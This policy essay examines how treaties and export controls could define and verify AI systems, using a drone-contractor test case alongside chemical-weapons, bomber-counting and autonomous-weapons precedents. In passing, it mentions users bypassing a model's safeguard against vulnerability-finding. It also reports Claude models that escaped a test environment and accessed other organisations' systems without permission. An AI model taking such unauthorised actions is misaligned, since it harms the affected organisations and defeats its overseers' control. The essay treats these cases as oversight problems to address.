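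In January 2023, investigators from the OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Chlorine is not on the treaty's lists, and a water company can lawfully store tonnes of it, but the two cylinders were chemical weapons because their chlorine was intended to harm people.

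Because the definition refers to types and quantities, inspectors don't have to rely on a holder's stated intentions. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of nerve agent, but it could hardly justify 50 kilograms. The definition also covers parts, so a shell specifically designed to release sarin is a chemical weapon even when it is empty.

The treaty adds three lists, or schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Schedule 1 contains chemicals such as sarin that have few peaceful uses, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total for permitted purposes. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which factories use in large quantities to make plastics, so a site has to declare it only above 30 tonnes a year. The ban also covers chemicals that are not on the lists. The Novichok nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in 2018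 was not on any schedule at the time, but it still counted as a chemical weapon because of its purpose. The parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 the following year.

A purpose test would cover the defence contractor's work at step (d) of the test case. The weights on the developer's public page would remain an ordinary product. The contractor's copy would become part of a covered object once the contractor decided to use it in drones for armed forces. Like the empty shell, the interface for assigning tasks would be covered even before anyone connected it. The amount of training compute would make no difference.

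However, a purpose test needs a purpose that states have agreed to prohibit or restrict, and they have not agreed to ban AI in drones as they have banned poison gas. Quantity would also be poor evidence of purpose, because one copy of the weights is enough to equip a thousand drones, and a company with a thousand copies on its servers may be running a chatbot. Lists would be hard to maintain too. Chemists can identify sarin by its structure wherever they find it, but a contractor could change a model file's checksum by altering one weight in a billion, and the model would work just as well.

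### Bombers defined by their equipment

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty in 1979. It never entered into force, but the United States kept to its main limits until 1986. One of those limits capped each country's launchers for multiple-warhead missiles and bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles at a combined 1,320. A B-52 without such missiles counted only towards a higher limit on all missile launchers and heavy bombers. In November 1986, the United States exceeded the 1,320 limit without building another aircraft, by equipping a 131st B-52 with cruise missiles.

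Each country watched the other mainly by satellite, so the difference in equipment had to be visible from above. The treaty's term was "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that show whether an aircraft can perform a particular mission. The Soviet Union promised to give 31 Myasishchev tankers features that would show they could not work as heavy bombers. A simpler mark was enough to distinguish existing heavy bombers with cruise missiles from those without. The US Air Force added rounded fairings where the wings of its missile-carrying B-52Gs met the fuselage so that Soviet analysts could count these aircraft, although the fairings were not needed to carry missiles.

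New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was in force from 2011 until February 2026. Each deployed heavy bomber equipped for nuclear weapons counted as one launcher and one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. A bomber converted to carry only non-nuclear weapons no longer counted towards the treaty's limits. On the B-1B, engineers welded metal sleeves into the attachment points for cruise missiles and removed the cable connectors that nuclear weapons would need. Inspectors could then examine the aircraft.

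Russia complained that it could not confirm that the 41 B-52H bombers the United States had converted could no longer use nuclear weapons. The two governments agreed that a bomber's equipment determined whether it counted under the treaty, but they disagreed about how permanent a conversion had to be.

An equipment rule fits step (d) closely. A drone would count once the contractor had connected it to a model that could assign it tasks, but an identical drone with only a manual controller would not, nor would the developer's model by itself. The AI Act's model rules miss this connection, which drafters could describe in one sentence. Detecting it would be much harder, because it would add no visible part, such as a fairing, to the drone.

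### Autonomous weapons defined by function

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. On 4 September 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report with a working definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which the international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Under paragraph 25, such a system consists of at least one weapon and other technical parts "operating together". The combination must be able to find a target, choose it and attack it, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

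The definition names no technology, so a system could meet it using a language model, a small image classifier or no machine learning at all. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the group's chair recorded that neither a system's primary function nor its design purpose matters. The experts had considered but did not adopt proposals based on those tests. A contractor could not avoid the definition by describing its drones as reconnaissance equipment if they could also find and attack people.

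The chair also explained how much a human can decide in advance while the system still falls within the definition. If soldiers identify a particular enemy formation, they have chosen a specific group of targets themselves. If they tell the system to attack any armoured vehicle it finds, they have chosen only a category and the system selects the targets, so it still falls within the definition.

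Earlier drafts, including the December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used a narrower phrase, a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. Sari explains the difference with a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not be functionally integrated with it, but the two might well be "operating together". The chair maintained that the new wording had the same meaning and only avoided a term that delegations understood in different ways, but Sari doubts this.

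In a modern military network, one sensor may detect a vehicle, a second may confirm what it is, and a computer elsewhere may pass the target to whichever weapon is closest. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so Sari concludes that people cannot always say in advance which components make up the weapon system. Read literally, the definition might cover a component just because it could contribute to an attack. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must check whether new weapons are lawful, and that check might then extend to sensors and analysis software that nobody regards as weapons.

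This uncertainty comes with a definition that can cover integration. At step (d), the definition applies if the contractor's drones are armed and the system can choose a target and attack it without an operator. It does not apply if the drones are unarmed, because the combination then contains no weapon. A system that requires an operator to approve every attack is harder to classify. The contractor would argue that the system cannot attack alone. But if anyone with access to the settings could switch the approval off, the other side would have a strong reply, because the definition refers to capability.

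The weights do not affect the answer in any of these cases. A copy of the model that runs a shop's chatbot is not operating together with a weapon, even if another copy is. If the drones could find and strike targets without the model, the contractor might have argued under the older wording that the model was like the weather station. The armed system would still have counted, but the model might not have been reviewed.

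The December 2025 draft also called for states to review changes to existing autonomous weapons that significantly affect the weapons' expected effects or how they identify, select and engage targets. Replacing a drone's target-recognition software would normally meet that condition, and states could determine this without calculating training compute.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross called a draft of the definition "workable and principled" and supported requirements for testing in realistic and variable conditions. It objected to the rules attached to the definition, because the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people and no longer limited attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The committee gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a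 time and then returns to ordinary service. A system that still treated the bus as a target could kill civilians.

These rules are not yet binding. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the treaty's 128 parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the states opposed. The parties instead gave the experts through 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. A campaign group had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

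The change of verb was deliberate. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a text from about two in the morning that still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. The working definition is also open to revision, and some states want it to have few consequences. Before the report was adopted, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data.

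### American controls on weights and on access

Export controls apply when something crosses a border or passes to a foreigner, so they must define precisely what is being transferred. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

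In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to export certain model weights. It covered closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights, if they were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It excluded open weights and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Because the rule controlled the weights themselves, a company would have needed a licence to copy them to a server abroad, while a foreign customer who sent questions to a model on a US server would have received no weights.

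In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The department also chose not to enforce the rule.

On 12 June 2026, the same department went much further. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. The requirement applied even to foreign nationals in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

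The department often uses private letters of this kind to stop sales to particular buyers, such as a Chinese company buying chip-making equipment. Just Security considers it unprecedented for a letter to cover every foreigner. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. The government believed users could bypass a safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that, with the safeguard bypassed, Fable 5 had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

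Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two departures from earlier practice. The department's letter treated the model itself as the controlled technology, whereas the 2025 rule had controlled only weights. The letter also treated API access as a release of that technology, although BIS had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

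In practice, the letter controlled a service. It relied partly on an end-use rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries. Such rules normally apply to particular countries and users, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using one to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

The end of the episode also matters for defining the covered object. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later, he withdrew the controls on both models after BIS had evaluated the risks of diversion "now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the classifier blocks the reported technique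 in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to another model. Such a classifier is part of the system around the main model, so the fix Anthropic described changed the system, even though the government had named the models as the controlled items. Anthropic could make this fix because it ran the service itself and had not published the weights.

BIS returned to remote access in November 2026 with a rule about hardware. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in, or with a parent company in, China and certain other places. The rule controls chips according to their end use. A data centre in a third country can therefore come under the rule when it takes on a new customer, even if it has bought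 no new equipment. This resembles integration in the test case, but the rule depends on who receives the computing power, regardless of what their models can do.

### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must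 register in advance until the final list takes effect.

The draft controls technologies, including software, but not online services. In this respect it is almost the reverse of Lutnick's letter. The developer of a restricted Chinese model would need a licence to install it on a foreign company's computers, but not to answer the company's requests from a server in China, even though the answers may be identical. The distinction makes sense if the aim is to stop others from obtaining and copying the technology. It does less to stop a customer from using the answers for something dangerous.

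Including agents is unusual because it suggests that scaffolding could need a licence even if the model inside it does not. How much scaffolding would need one depends on the final wording. Many open-source projects have already published ordinary loops that call a search engine, so the exemption would presumably cover those.

### Export controls at step (d)

The table applies these rules to the contractor.

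| Rule | Controlled item | Effect at step (d) |
|---|---|---|
| US rule of January 2025 | Weights of powerful closed models | None, because the weights are open |
| US letter of June 2026 | Two named models and access to them | None, because the contractor uses another model |
| US rule of November 2026 | Advanced chips, according to end use | Only if a data centre provides significant computing power to a covered company |
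| China's draft | Listed technologies, but not online access | Public weights are exempt, but exporting new agent software from China might need a licence |

Older controls on arms cover the contractor's work better. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some 40 states coordinate their export controls, has a munitions list that includes drones "specially designed or modified for military use" and software specially designed or modified to operate them. Most members require a licence to export items on the list. The interface at step (d) would almost certainly qualify, though the general-purpose model would not. Because it includes the words "or modified", the definition covers what an integrator has done, and it needs no threshold for the model.

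The contractor, though, needs no export licence to sell the system to its own country's armed forces. Export controls can delay the spread of a technology to other states, but a government that writes them for that purpose has not agreed to limit its own forces.

The new American controls on models are also difficult to apply because parts of them are not public. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the government has not published its framework for early access to advanced models, so it is unclear which models the framework covers. A company can still comply if officials tell it privately what is covered, but the framework reveals very little to other states that might want to know whether the United States would accept similar limits on itself.

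### Why integration is harder to count than bombs

Converting a bomber takes engineers, tools and a hangar. Reversing the conversion would take further work on each aircraft, and the other side might notice before many were ready. A conversion rule works only if reversing the conversion takes longer than detecting that a country has started to do so.

The contractor at step (d) could disconnect the model from the drones in minutes by deleting the interface software, and reconnect it just as quickly after an inspector had left. One update could reach every drone in a fleet. The drones would look the same throughout. Even a government that had removed the software in good faith would find it hard to prove that nobody had kept a copy.

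Chemicals are a closer comparison, because nobody can tell from a cylinder of chlorine what its owner intends to do with it. But producing a large stock of nerve agent requires a plant and precursors, and inspectors can take samples. Destroying a stock also eliminates it permanently, as the United States did in July 2023 with the last of the world's declared chemical weapons. Deleting a model file destroys only one copy, and if the developer had released the weights openly, they would still be on thousands of computers.

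Parts of the contractor's system are physical. A drone needs sensors and a radio link, and to attack anything it must also carry a weapon or act as one. A treaty could count drones with fixtures for weapons, as SALT II counted bombers equipped for cruise missiles. But soldiers have learned to attach grenades to cheap civilian drones with small 3D-printed parts, so the visible difference between armed and unarmed drones may be slight and quick to remove.

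Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile had under its nose cone, so SALT II counted every missile of a type as having multiple warheads once the country had tested one of that type with them. A similar rule for drones would count every drone of a type once anyone had shown that a model could direct one in an attack. The contractor could then delete and reinstall its software without changing the count. But the rule would also count many drones that had never been connected to a model, and governments that use the same type for mapping, rescue and artillery spotting would have to accept limits on all of them.

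## What proposed AI treaties would cover, and what could be checked

Most proposals for a treaty on advanced AI would cover training, because it takes thousands of expensive chips and other countries have some chance of noticing it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a set number of computing operations. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a threshold of 10<sup>21</sup> operations, about a three-hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the campaign group PauseAI proposed 10<sup>25</sup>.

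### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues used their review to design their own treaty. It would set "a compute threshold above which development should be regulated". Ideally it would cover both civilian and military models, whether a company or a public body developed them, so a defence ministry that trained a large model would have the same duties as a company.

AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would evaluate each model above the threshold while its developer was still training it. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause. Auditors would also check the developer's security and management.

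The clause covers the trained model and doesn't mention tools or scaffolding. It is undecided whether computation at the time of use counts. Scholefield and colleagues, who note that researchers disagree about this, would leave the method of calculation to the institutes.

Counting computation in use would not by itself bring tools into scope. A language model with N weights needs roughly 2N operations for each token it processes in use, compared with about 6N in training. A model with 250 billion weights would therefore reach a total of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in use after 20 trillion tokens. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could process that many within weeks, while the contractor's drones in the test case might never do so, so a running total would mostly measure a product's popularity. Computation per task would be a better guide to capability, but to limit it, somebody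 would have to decide where a task ends, and an agent may work for days on one instruction.

### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants governments to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than people until there is a known way to do it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

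The draft defines AI as "a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning, or taking actions", which would include an agent with its tools. In Article I, states promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means". Building a superintelligence by adding very advanced scaffolding to an ordinary model would therefore break the treaty.

The numerical limits are narrower because they apply to a training run, which the draft defines as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". States would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval. States would also ban further training above 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models that existed when the treaty began.

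Suppose the developer in the test case had used 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations before the treaty began. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using weights that are already public, so the treaty would try to prevent only large modifications. All four steps would remain lawful. An integrator could even train the model to use new tools, as long as the training was small. Toolformer's extra training took about 1.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, far too few to need approval.

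The draft is stricter about research than about use. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes "methods that do not change the parameters of a trained model", such as prompting. But in their commentary on Article VIII, Scher and colleagues include better algorithms for running models in the research that states would have to restrict. A researcher who invented a much more powerful general-purpose scaffold might therefore break the rules, while a company that connected an existing agent to a new database would not.

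Scher and colleagues chose to limit training partly because controlling use would be far more intrusive. If a model that could cause a catastrophe already existed, they write, governments would have to control both training and use. They judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously have such capabilities, but developers have released much stronger ones since. Each new open-weight model adds to what a treaty covering only future training would leave out.

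Scher and colleagues would not exempt armed forces, although inspectors could use different methods at sensitive sites, such as more automatic monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues concede that other countries might find this unfair.

### Limits based on risk or use

A treaty could instead prohibit AI above a certain level of risk, however much computation was involved. Scholefield and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others for a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to later protocols. Nobody could develop AI beyond a red line of "unacceptable risk" until "adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". Only an international laboratory could develop AI with a risk below that line but above a "tolerable" level.

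Tools and computation at the time of use could both count under this clause if they raised the risk. But the clause prohibits development, so someone would have to judge the risk before integrators had connected the model to anything. States would also have to agree on how to measure the risk. The UK's AI safety institute has acknowledged that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a beginner make a weapon. He suggests designing tests whose results would persuade policymakers to act, such as a randomised trial of whether people without training could make a weapon with a model's help.

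A ban on a particular use would avoid some of this difficulty. The working definition of autonomous weapons, for example, covers armed drones that choose and attack targets without an operator, whatever model they contain. States would not need to measure the model's general capability, but they would have to find out what the drones could do.

### The American framework for early access

Governments have also made arrangements directly with AI developers. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June, President Trump ordered a broader voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

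The order applies to a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". A developer can ask whether its unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence.

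This category depends on measured capability, so it could include a small model that is unusually good at finding software faults. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the government had received early access to Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber as well as to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes covered models as highly capable and general-purpose, but the order contains no such condition.

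Whether tools count depends on how the NSA runs its benchmark. A model with a command line and security software would probably score much higher than the same model with only a text box. But the result is used to classify the model, and the framework is for developers. If an integrator later built a better hacking agent from a model below the threshold, the integrator would have no reason under the order to contact the government.

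The framework is secret. A White House official told Semafor that the government had finished it by the 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). In September, a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Keeping a cyber benchmark secret makes some sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on it. It is harder to see why the government should also conceal the general terms of access.

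### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The two-page text applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Under the accord, these companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended) during training and deployment. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check those controls, and an independent board committee should oversee the work.

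The Accord covers more than the weights. Under it, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, which a model can do only if something connects it to those systems. Mascellino links this promise to four cases, reported by Anthropic, in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and to similar incidents disclosed by Meta and OpenAI. In such cases, the developer can fix the test environment as well as the model.

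Tools and scaffolding therefore matter under the Accord when a signatory supplies or supervises them, but the contractor at step (d) is not a signatory. The signatories are responsible for most of the checking, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of the Accord's terms as "police yourselves". Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text leaves open turning its measures into law later.

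### Covering the developer as a whole

The Accord resembles a more general alternative, in which the law covers a company and everything it does with advanced AI. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this kind of regulation in 2025. The main argument for it, given in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that rules that apply to models above a threshold soon become outdated because "the frontier is in constant and rapid motion", whereas companies change more slowly. Under this approach, a regulator could examine all of a company's models, including those only its staff use, along with its research, business practices and approach to safety.

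Under this approach, the regulator would not have to decide whether an internal research agent had reached the market or whether a safety filter belonged to the model, which are awkward questions under the AI Act. If the developer built the scaffolding, the regulator could examine that too.

But drafters still need a way to choose which companies to cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four kinds of threshold: the developer's characteristics, such as its number of employees; the cost of building a model; the model's performance; and the model's impact, such as its number of commercial users. The report suggests using test results if the aim is to discourage misuse of dangerous capabilities. A law that chose companies this way would still depend on measuring models, which is difficult.

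Gardhouse and colleagues object that rules for large developers may miss highly capable agents from smaller organisations. They cite the California and New York laws as examples of rules based on the developer. California's law is based partly on the developer and partly on the model, since it reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue but uses training compute to decide which models count. A small integrator using someone else's model meets neither criterion.

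Treaties pose a further problem because the most important developer might be a government. A state that agreed to inspections of large companies could avoid them by moving its military work into a ministry. Drafters would have to cover public bodies explicitly, as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty does in its rules on models.

### The case against covering artefacts

Gardhouse and colleagues go further and criticise any regulation organised around an artefact, meaning a distinct technical object such as a model or system. An agent's risks depend on its environment, tools and permissions. After a regulator has classified the agent, these can change without adding any legal duties.

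Gardhouse and colleagues also describe a "many-hands problem", in which several organisations shape what an agent does and none of them has all the information. A tool may come from a company that provides neither the model nor the system. When agents from different companies deal with one another, no company can see the whole exchange. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that a single body, such as the EU's AI Office, collect the information that companies already report. They also want regulators to be able to see how agents behave after a product's release, because reports written before then would still go out of date.

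They also suggest making more use of laws that already govern an agent's surroundings, including contract law, liability for harm, and financial regulation. For example, a bank must already control who can move its customers' money. A regulator could apply that duty to an agent with access to payments without first deciding which parts of the agent count as the model.

This approach works best where the surroundings are already well regulated. It would do much less about the contractor's drones, because people harmed in war can seldom sue the army responsible. A treaty also needs to cover something that states can declare and inspect. If it covered "the environment in which agents operate" instead of artefacts, two governments could disagree in good faith about whether either had complied. The criticism is a good reason to include tools and permissions in the object a treaty covers, but not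 to stop defining such an object.

### What a verifier would have to observe

Each possible object requires a verifier to look for something different. The periods in the table are rough estimates.

| Covered object | What the verifier must observe | What outsiders can see | How long a finding stays valid | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and training runs | Where large clusters are and whether they are training a model | Buildings, power use and chip sales | Months for a count of chips; for their use, only while monitoring continues | Data centre sites, training code and data |
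| File of weights | The file's checksum and the model's test results | Everything if the weights are open, otherwise only the model's answers | Until somebody changes the file; test results date sooner, as tools improve | The weights |
| Running configuration | Prompts, tools, permissions, memory and data connections | Almost nothing | Minutes | Customers' records, or military plans and sensor data |
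| Company's practices | Records, tests and what staff do | Published reports and what whistleblowers disclose | Months | Research plans and unreleased models |
| Use | What the system did and on whose instructions | Some of the effects | Permanently for a past event, but not for the next one | Operations, targets and victims' data |

Chips are the easiest to observe. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in making them involve only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each item controlled by the main group of nuclear suppliers has between six and 59 manufacturers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips or their equivalent. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100.

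Their draft would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. A hidden cluster at that limit, used efficiently, would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach the banned level of 10<sup>24</sup>. Inspectors could restrict the connections between chips in declared facilities, because training needs much faster communication than running a finished model. They could also measure power and heat.

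Some checks reveal little more than whether a chip is in use. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with other work cannot answer in time, but the auditor does not learn what that work is.

An auditor can query a closed model as an ordinary user would, but a thorough evaluation may require access to the weights, which the owner wants to protect. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who expect that safety institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries. Other states would then have to trust the results.

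Checking company practices has a precedent in the nuclear industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends teams to power plants to read procedures and interview staff about their attitudes to safety. Similar visits to an AI company could reveal that managers routinely ignored warnings, which satellites could not detect. But they would reveal little about a customer that had downloaded the company's model.

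### Why a running configuration is the hardest to check

The configuration is the only object in the table that changes at every step of the test case. It includes the document search, the software tools and the drone interface, so a law covering it could apply to each new connection. But most of it is text and settings, which the contractor can replace before an inspector can reach the site.

Methods for checking chips can show that a data centre is running a model instead of training one, but running a model for a chat page looks much the same as running it for drones. The contractor may not even need a data centre. A model with 250 billion weights takes up 500 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so the contractor could run the model on half the computing power that MIRI's draft lets anyone keep without monitoring.

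Inspectors could learn more in a declared facility by rerunning some of its computations. MIRI's draft lets them do this after asking the operator to declare what its chips did. For a model written as y = f(x; θ), the operator would hand over the input x, the output y, the weights θ and a record of any random choices, and the inspectors would check that the model produced y. If one run in 1,000 did not match its declaration, a random sample of 3,000 runs would include at least one mismatch about 95% of the time.

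This would reveal a great deal about the configuration, because x includes the system prompt, the tool list and any retrieved documents. It would also give inspectors the most sensitive information. A company's x may contain customers' medical records, and an army's may contain sensor data and the positions of its own troops. The check would still not show what other software did with y. The same output could move a simulated drone or a real one, depending on what received it.

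There may also be too many configurations to inspect. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025. If they all worked in pairs and each pair inspected one configuration a week, they could inspect about 3,000 a year. A single popular model may have more integrators than that, and many of them would have changed their products before the inspectors reported their results.

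Treaty drafters have a strong incentive to leave out what they cannot check. Scher and colleagues mention that the 1963 nuclear test ban did not cover underground tests, which were hard to detect. They acknowledge a similar difficulty in AI, where it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one dangerously.

### Whether combining objects helps

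A combination of checks works best for a new model that its developer keeps on its own servers. Inspectors can use a register of chips to find where a large training run could take place. They can approve the run and test the model with tools connected before its release. Afterwards, the developer can see which tools customers connect, and an outside auditor can check whether the developer responds to dangerous ones. The results of each check show where to look next, and the auditor doesn't need to inspect every customer.

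If the developer publishes the weights, inspectors can still examine the training and the original file, but nobody has a list of the configurations for them to check. A treaty that covers integration might therefore have to regulate the decision to publish as well. Restricting publication would prevent many harmless users from studying and adapting the model.

Suppose a treaty covered all five objects, and the contractor secretly built its system from a model that was already public. Its eight chips would fall below the monitoring limit. Its model file would match the public one, and its staff would have trained nothing, so rules for developers would not apply. Only the rules on configuration and use would cover the drones, and inspectors would need a reason to visit. A whistleblower might provide one, or investigators might recover a drone's computer after an attack.

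States could make such a visit more useful by requiring military integrators to keep a record of every configuration. To protect secrets, an army could at first give the inspectors only a checksum of each record, then produce the record itself if another state challenged it. The inspectors would learn nothing from the checksum alone, but they would notice if the army later changed the record. An army could still leave a configuration out of the records, so the method would work better for settling a dispute about a known system than for finding a hidden one.

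Adding more objects to an agreement helps less if all the checks depend on counting chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a hidden cluster of 16 H100s could do in 27 days what would have taken it two years at the start. Their draft therefore also restricts research and relies on interviews and whistleblowers, who might report a secret project however few chips it used.
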